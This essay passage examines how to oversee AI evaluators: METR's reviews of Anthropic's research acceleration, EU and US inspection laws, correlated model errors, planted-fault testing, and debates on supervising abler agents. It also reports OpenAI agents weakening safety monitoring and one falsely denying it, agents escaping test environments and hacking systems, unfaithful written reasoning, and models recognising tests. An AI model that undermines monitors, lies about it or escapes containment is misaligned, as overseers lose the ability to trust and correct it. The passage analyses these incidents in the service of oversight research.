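On the day the news broke, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as a goal it was still working towards. Such a document is a brief, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right about where the work is heading, AI agents will write much of it.

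Monitoring after the tests has also had gaps. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News. Two days later the evaluation group METR reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the system. Anyone who relied on the monitor's reports would have seen no alarms from those runs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

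### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but put the speedup at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a California nonprofit that read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

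The sentence in the public report was accurate, as were many sentences in the white paper on Iraq, but a reader of either document could not tell how close the judgement had been. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

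METR then did its own study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

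On a combined index of benchmarks, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them work 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, so people who work with an AI every day are apparently not reliable judges of how much it contributes.

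The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed in general terms what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Weber attacked official secrecy but accepted that a firm has reason to keep secrets from competitors, which is the kind of reason Anthropic gave. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material served each purpose.

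METR also depended on Anthropic for its information. The company could decline requests for data, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. It therefore seems to have examined Anthropic's data partly with Anthropic's models. If those models were biased in the company's favour, METR might not have noticed. Still, METR's conclusion was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own published wording.

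Anthropic had agreed to all of this voluntarily, and earlier inspections had different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a pilot in which four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

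| Inspection | What the inspectors saw | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Top internal models and their raw reasoning | Little that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; redacted nothing |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

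Companies therefore sometimes leave a review untouched even when they could block it. OpenAI has begun a more formal arrangement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first on-site assessors and published procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

METR's assessment seems to have had some effect. Five days after it appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that it required redactions, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he also urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version.

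### What inspectors can demand by law

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can demand documents first. If these aren't enough, it can examine the model itself, through a technical interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine. This is a strong position by the four tests, since the Commission can choose what to ask, get an answer from its own experts and order a company to withdraw a model.

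The Act's main weakness is that it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission would have had no say over GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI was testing it, or over the internal models that made METR's estimate possible.

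American states have relied mostly on companies to report on themselves. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws depend on the company to alert regulators, so an incident that its monitors miss will not be reported.

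Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An annual audit is a form of police-patrol oversight, and how much auditors find will depend on whether they can choose which logs to open or must start from the company's own summary. The audits may also come late. By METR's benchmark estimate, Anthropic's progress over the past year equaled about two years at its earlier rate, so an annual auditor could be examining models that the company has already replaced.

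## Which controls on officials also work on AI evaluators

An annual audit can miss a model that the company has already replaced because audits, like most controls on officials, depend on the person or system they examine staying in place for a while. Every control in the earlier cases relied on some condition like this. A few of these conditions hold better for AI evaluators than they did for officials, and others do not hold at all.

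| Control | It worked on officials when | With an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and access to files | Someone with a motive to look could see the files and question witnesses | Logs and reruns beat any paper file, but the supplier keeps the model and its training data |
| Duty to read an adequate summary | Somebody knew what the summary had left out | Overseers can test summaries against the whole file |
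| Rival advisers | The rivals knew different things and had to answer each other | Models from different companies share many mistakes |
| Counter-staff | They answered to the decision-maker and were good enough to object | Cheap to set up, but a weak checker adds little |
| Procedures and reasons | The reasons constrained the decision | Overseers can check a reason as a claim, but it may not have produced the verdict |
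| Dismissal and careers | Officials had something to lose | Only the supplier and the human users do |
| Professional standards | Colleagues saw the work and consciences differed | Every copy of a model has the same standards |
| Written objection | Objecting was awkward for the official, and overruling was awkward for the minister | Only the minister's half carries over |
| Complaints | The mistake hurt someone who could tell | No change |

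### Logs, reruns and the supplier's secrets

Weber wanted parliament to have files and sworn witnesses because the facts of a case otherwise stayed inside the ministry. An AI evaluator can leave far better files than a ministry does, because software can store the documents the evaluator received, its instructions and everything it wrote. An engineer can then run the case again from the same starting point, which a committee of inquiry could not do with an official.

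An overseer can also rerun the case with one detail changed. Suppose an evaluator gives a safety report 8 out of 10. The overseer can put a different company's name on the report, or delete its reassuring first page, and see whether the score changes. Christensen needed many councillors to show that "60% satisfied" wins more support than "40% dissatisfied", because a councillor who has seen one version can't judge the other as if it were new. An overseer can run the same experiment on an AI evaluator in an afternoon.

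Asking an evaluator exactly the same question again is less useful, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of the code that describes a chip's circuits. The models had to judge whether each piece of code met its specification. Three of them answered every item five times, with some randomness switched on. They gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of items, and taking the majority verdict did not make them more accurate.

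Logs also record only what went into the model and what came out. To find out why an input produced an output, researchers need the model itself and, ideally, its training data, which the supplier usually keeps. Rost cites the American case *State v. Loomis* (2016), about a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the program's score if they were warned about its limits, but it could not make the company, which claimed trade secrecy, disclose the method. Here a contractor kept the kind of secret that Weber attributed to officials. Reruns also depend on the supplier, because they become impossible once it retires the old version. A buyer with enough bargaining power could write continued access into the contract, but most of the overseer's advantage over a committee of inquiry would then depend on a clause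 the supplier had agreed to.

The duty to read an adequate summary is easier to enforce with AI evaluators in one respect: an overseer can put an important fact into a file, check whether the summary includes it, and repeat the test with hundreds of files. Courts could only judge officials' summaries one at a time, after somebody sued. In the Ranger 68 case, the summary's fault came to light because the mining company knew what was in its own letters.

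### Rival evaluators that make the same mistakes

Kings, presidents and senators tried to learn from disagreement among their advisers. An overseer can do this cheaply by having models from two companies evaluate the same work. How much that helps depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

Suppose evaluators A and B each miss 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, A misses 100. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all faults get past both. But if B misses 60 of those 100, 6% get past both. B's error rate is still 10%, because it also misses 40 of the 900 faults that A catches. An overseer who knew only the two error rates could not tell these cases apart, and by assuming the mistakes were unrelated could underestimate the share of faults that gets past both by a factor of six.

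There is considerable evidence that models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. On a second set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% is the rate of matching wrong answers, not joint misses, so it does not directly justify the 60% in the example.) More accurate models had more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often.

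Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how alike two models are by compressing their written answers together, as a zip program would, because texts with shared patterns compress better. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing unlike models therefore seems to remove about half of this shared error. Supplier names and similarity of meaning between answers are both poor guides to which models are unlike.

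Voting does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so an overseer would have done better to look at the questions on which the models disagreed than to count votes.

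Asking each model the same question repeatedly and comparing answers across suppliers can still miss errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 46 hard science questions to one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong option, each usually repeated it when asked again. The test was small and exploratory, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

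Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade two others. It judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues explain one way this happens. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, and it marks down a better model for right answers to questions the judge would have got wrong. A company that grades a new model with an older one may therefore get a score that is too low overall and still miss the mistakes the two models share.

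An overseer mostly searches for faults, which is different from answering multiple-choice questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%, a worthwhile gain of about 21 errors. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its difference from Claude. The mixed pair still missed more than two in five errors. In Mahmud's tests, where the best reviewers were already right about 97% of the time, a panel of three models from different companies only matched the best single reviewer.

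So agreement between AI evaluators is weak evidence that the work is sound, while disagreement is a useful sign of trouble. In the example with A and B, 80 of the 1,000 faults are caught by only one evaluator, and a human who examined every disagreement would see all 80. Readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq would have learned more from the Energy Department's dissent about the tubes than from the phrase "most agencies".

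Rival models have an advantage over rival departments because none has a budget to defend or a rank that silences the others. George's multiple advocacy needed a manager to even out such differences. But it still matters when the models see each other's findings. In an earlier pilot of Song's, AI reviewers working in a chain could see the previous reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them. It seems better to collect each model's findings separately and then let the models criticise one another, as Kennedy's advisers did when they wrote up their cases in groups and then exchanged papers.

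### Counter-staff that the overseer can afford

Congress employed thousands of people to check what agencies told it, which no individual minister or safety researcher can do. An AI model that works only for the overseer is a cheap substitute if it is good enough to find problems. Song's cheapest outside reviewer found no more problems than a fresh session of the model that had written the material did. An organisation that buys a second opinion from the cheapest model may get a review that is formally independent but adds little.

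Human experts will probably remain useful as counter-staff, though perhaps not because they find the most faults. In one peer-review test reported in *PRISM* (2026), an AI system found 64% of the critical flaws in research papers, while the human baseline found 31%. The human reviewers were short of time, as overseers generally are. People may contribute more by identifying information the system was not given and by designing the tests it must pass.

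### Planting faults to measure the overseer

Ministers rarely learn how many bad submissions they have signed. An overseer of AI can estimate how many faults get through by hiding known ones in the work and counting how many get caught. Airport security agencies already test their staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 pieces of code a week. An AI evaluator reads them all, and a team of engineers decides what to accept based on its reports. One week somebody outside the team secretly plants 50 faults. The evaluator flags 45 of them. The engineers wrongly dismiss five of these flags and find none of the five faults that the evaluator missed, so the team catches 40 of the 50, or 80%. In the same week the team finds 120 real faults. If it catches real faults at the same rate, there were 150 of them and it missed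 30.

With only 50 planted faults, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, so between 13 and 62 real faults could have got through. Planting more would narrow the range. The evaluator missed half of the planted faults that got through, and engineers overruled it on the other half. The engineers caught none that the evaluator had missed. The company could separately test how engineers respond when the evaluator is wrong by editing its reports to approve work with known faults.

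Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the team's catch rate look too high. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 designs and found that, across twelve models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones, about three times as many. Most of the planted bugs came from changing a single operator in correct code. The real ones came from language models trying and failing to write correct code, so the surrounding code looked right. If the company's real faults were also three times as likely to be missed, the team would be catching 40% of them, the week's true total would be 300, and 180 would have got through instead of 30. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies elsewhere. It is safer to treat a catch rate for planted faults as the best the team is likely to do, and to plant faults that people or models made by accident in earlier work.

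The planted faults also need to be real. Mahmud's original set of 120 "buggy" designs included six that worked properly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation software. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Recent models increasingly recognise tests, and an evaluator that recognises one may behave differently, so the planted work has to look like the rest.

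Planted faults can also show how much work one person can oversee, which management researchers call the span of control. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how many AI agents a human expert can supervise without too much fatigue or too many errors. A company could plant the same number of faults on days when each engineer reviews 50, 100 or 200 items, and see where the catch rate drops. It would then be measuring the decline in a busy principal's attention that Aghion and Tirole could only assume.

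### Reasons that may not be the cause

Courts and legislatures ask officials for reasons partly because writing them makes officials think, and partly because outsiders can check them. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so writing reasons can help it reach a verdict only if the reasons come first. If a form asks for the verdict first, the model gives it before working anything out.

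Mahmud found 15 reviews in which a model gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite one. In one, a model approved a circuit, then explained that it was the wrong kind and therefore buggy. All 15 verdicts were correct when the form asked for the reasons first. This change also raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three of the weaker models. Telling them to reason step by step after giving the verdict did not help. Officials at the Australian immigration department drafted the minister's reasons for cancelling a visa before he had made a decision, which could cause a similar problem.

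Even when an AI evaluator writes its reasons before its verdict, they may leave out what produced the verdict. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When their model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. That model is long out of date, but nobody has shown that the written reasoning of later models always includes what influenced their answers.

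This matters less if the overseer treats a reason as a claim to check. Mahmud had other models, and then a person, check the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections, and 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. One model flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%, so it was often right by luck. Judges do something similar with reasons that officials drafted for a minister. They can test whether the reasons fit the evidence without knowing what the minister was thinking.

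Procedures need more adjustment, because they are designed for a decision-maker who stays the same from start to finish, and a supplier can update an AI evaluator overnight. Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A sufficiently important change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new procedure. Judges would defer to agencies because they had audited their systems to a set standard, rather than because of their expertise. A dossier could become another of the paper trails that Caputo criticises. It would be harder to fake if it had to include the share of deliberately planted faults that the system caught, and if someone outside the agency planted them.

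### Evaluators with nothing to lose

Many controls on officials work because officials can lose something. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that accountability requires somebody who responds to penalties, and that people respond because they value promotion, security and their limited time. An AI evaluator has no career, and although its developer can reward and correct it during training, Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers do not notice. Lupia and McCubbins counted a penalty for lying among the conditions that let a layperson learn from an expert. With AI, the penalty has to fall on the company that supplies the evaluator or on the people who use it. Fines and contracts can do this if the supplier would lose more from a missed fault than from an unwelcome warning.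 A company that evaluates its own models may well have the opposite incentive.

An overseer can switch from one of today's AI evaluators to another in minutes, so Rost goes too far in thinking that replacing personnel, which legislators can do with central bankers, has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. But switching has no deterrent effect, because the prospect of being replaced does not make a model work more carefully. Switching is also dangerously easy to abuse. In Ghana, an official who insisted on the tender rules could be transferred to another district, but the transfer was visible and the official could talk about it. A manager who dislikes an AI evaluator's verdict can try four more models, keep the one that approves, and mention only that one. Companies can prevent this by choosing the evaluator before the work exists and logging every run.

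Friedrich's hope that professional standards would keep experts honest has a partial equivalent in the standards that developers train into a model. Every copy of the model has these standards, and they need not weaken where supervision is lax, as Finer thought human conscience would. But Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that a civil service gains its stability from officials whose moral outlooks differ and who correct one another. In an office of 500 people, someone will probably question a bad instruction or tell a journalist, whereas 500 copies of one model will probably all respond to it in much the same way.

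Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from studies of organisations to explain why AI agents may not object to an instruction. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking. An "authority gradient", a term from aviation, is a difference in rank or experience large enough that the junior person keeps quiet. Models learn in training to follow instructions and to please, so they may carry out any instruction that is not clearly prohibited. In a chain of agents, each may pass a slightly wrong instruction to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous.

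Even then, an evaluator's objection would carry less weight than a permanent secretary's request for a ministerial direction, because AI reviewers can object too often. Mahmud's twelve models wrongly rejected 325 of the 1,368 correct designs they saw and missed 59 of the 1,368 faulty ones. Half the designs in that test were faulty. If only 50 in 1,000 were, a reviewer with average error rates would flag 48 faulty designs and 226 correct ones. More than four in five alarms would be false, and engineers would soon learn to ignore them. With the best reviewer's error rates, there would be about 49 real alarms and 17 false ones.

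Overseers could make objections scarce by limiting an evaluator to, say, ten formal ones a week, so that it has to save them for the worst cases. They can easily copy the other half of the British arrangement by requiring a manager who wants to go ahead despite a formal objection to write down why and send a copy to an auditor. This relies on the manager having a reputation to lose, as managers still do.

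Complaints from affected people can expose mistakes by AI evaluators as well as by officials. But they miss mistakes that hurt no one in particular, such as an evaluator passing a deceptive model. To find out whether an evaluator makes such mistakes, the people relying on it have to plant faults and check whether it catches them.

### If the evaluator is far abler than the overseer

The cases mostly concern officials who knew more than their masters, and a minister with ten years to study pensions could have caught up. AI evaluators may also become more capable than their overseers, by a growing margin. People who have thought about this disagree on how far the lessons from officials would then apply.

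The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large principal-agent literature counts against the fear that capable AI systems will gradually take control from the people who delegate to them. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that it provides little evidence either way. Economists measure the "agency rents" an agent gains from the principal's ignorance, such as a day's pay for a builder who went to the beach. A theory about the size of these rents does not predict what AI systems would do with the influence they had accumulated. The models also rarely include an agent smarter than its principal, they assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and their results are sensitive to their assumptions. Carlier and Davidson did think that new models could help estimate the size of such rents.

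Hanson answered in the comments that one can make this complaint about any theory, and that people who consider AI radically different should carry the burden of argument. He and Carlier also disagreed about models in which the principal is unaware of things the agent might do. Carlier had heard from economists that such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the conclusions of supply and demand models also follow almost directly from their assumptions.

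The models in the earlier sections support Carlier and Davidson on the narrow point. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who makes enough effort can always learn which project is best, so the model leaves out a principal who could study for a year and still not understand. Hanson's point is a reasonable guide to present evaluators, because overseers today mostly lack time and information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further, arguing that even AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals fit concepts economists already have. That may be so, but a concept of hidden agendas does not give overseers a way to find them, and economists' usual remedies rely on rewards that the agent values.

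Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, proposed a way to avoid depending on any single powerful system. In his "open agency", people give a goal to several models, which produce competing plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans, separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, and others monitor the results. Each task has a budget and a deadline. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he restates the underlying idea that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity".

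Drexler's arrangement resembles the royal councils that Weber described, and it addresses their main problem because no single adviser controls both the options and the evidence about them. It could also give a minister more control over the question. Asking a model for twenty plans and rejecting nineteen takes little effort and offends nobody, whereas officials who want their third option chosen will not willingly write seventeen more. But Drexler requires the critics and monitors to be diverse and independent, and the studies of shared errors show that this is hard to achieve. He notes that one large model could fill every role, which would make the separation mostly nominal. Separate models could also fail to provide independent views. Crossman's cabinet committees drew on separate departments, but their officials had agreed on the answer beforehand, and models that learned from much the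 same text can agree without any coordination. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, but this rule would favour whichever system explains itself most persuasively.

Rost, the most pessimistic of these writers, argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those in charge and those they oversee have minds of roughly equal power. This comparability helps legislators oversee central banks. Few legislators can follow a bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation met the target, question the governor in public and appoint somebody else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost expects them to fail together when the agent is far abler than its overseers, since each depends on the overseers being able to judge its performance. Such an agent could also influence the figures used to assess it.

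Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect, which better tools might fix, from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access. The risk is illustrated by the Roman dictator, who held emergency power for at most six months. The system worked while he was not much stronger than the society around him and expected to live in it afterwards. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Later emergency powers have tended to grow and outlast the emergency.

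The cases suggest that overseers can manage with less comparability than Rost's argument implies. Ugandan councillors checked the accounts of better-educated officials by asking a headmaster how much money had arrived. The operator of the healthcare platform tested code she could not read by having her agents recreate old failures. Planted faults work similarly, because whoever hides a fault needs to know only where it is. Each check relies on a fact that somebody can establish without the expert's help. Rost's argument is strongest where no such fact is available, as with whether a new model would deceive its developers a year from now. An evaluator's opinion may be the best evidence anyone has on that question.

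Rost was also analysing a hypothetical superintelligence with binding authority, not an adviser, and accepts that the result might change if several systems checked one another. One could object that such a system was bound to fail standards built for human government. Rost replies that central banks and emergency powers had mixed results under the same standards, so not everything fails them.

Others see AI as less new. In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans described large AI models as a "cultural and social technology", like writing, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use what other people have learned. A market price summarises more about supply and demand than any buyer could know. Societies regulated markets without understanding every price, and they controlled ministries through audits, statistics and courts although no one person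 understood everything a ministry did. Schmitz and Bryson similarly regard AI in government as a continuation of Weber's rationalisation, in which rules and records make an organisation's work easier to inspect.

This view fits the cases where control came from outside, through auditors, files and complaints, but it fits less well where officials raised the alarm themselves. Tim Lankester objected to the Pergau dam, Richard Foster testified about the Medicare estimate, and the State Department's analysts wrote their doubts into the text. Bureaucracies have been controllable partly because the people in them sometimes refuse or tell somebody, and an organisation that replaces those people with software loses that protection even if its rules stay the same.

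Schmitz and Bryson would accept AI in a bureaucracy only if human lines of responsibility stay clear, users can verify that the system works, and the system does not weaken the bureaucracy's capacity to carry out the law and provide stability. An immigration department could verify AI summaries of visa files by comparing a sample with the letters. Verification is much harder for tests of deception, which have no known correct answers to check against.
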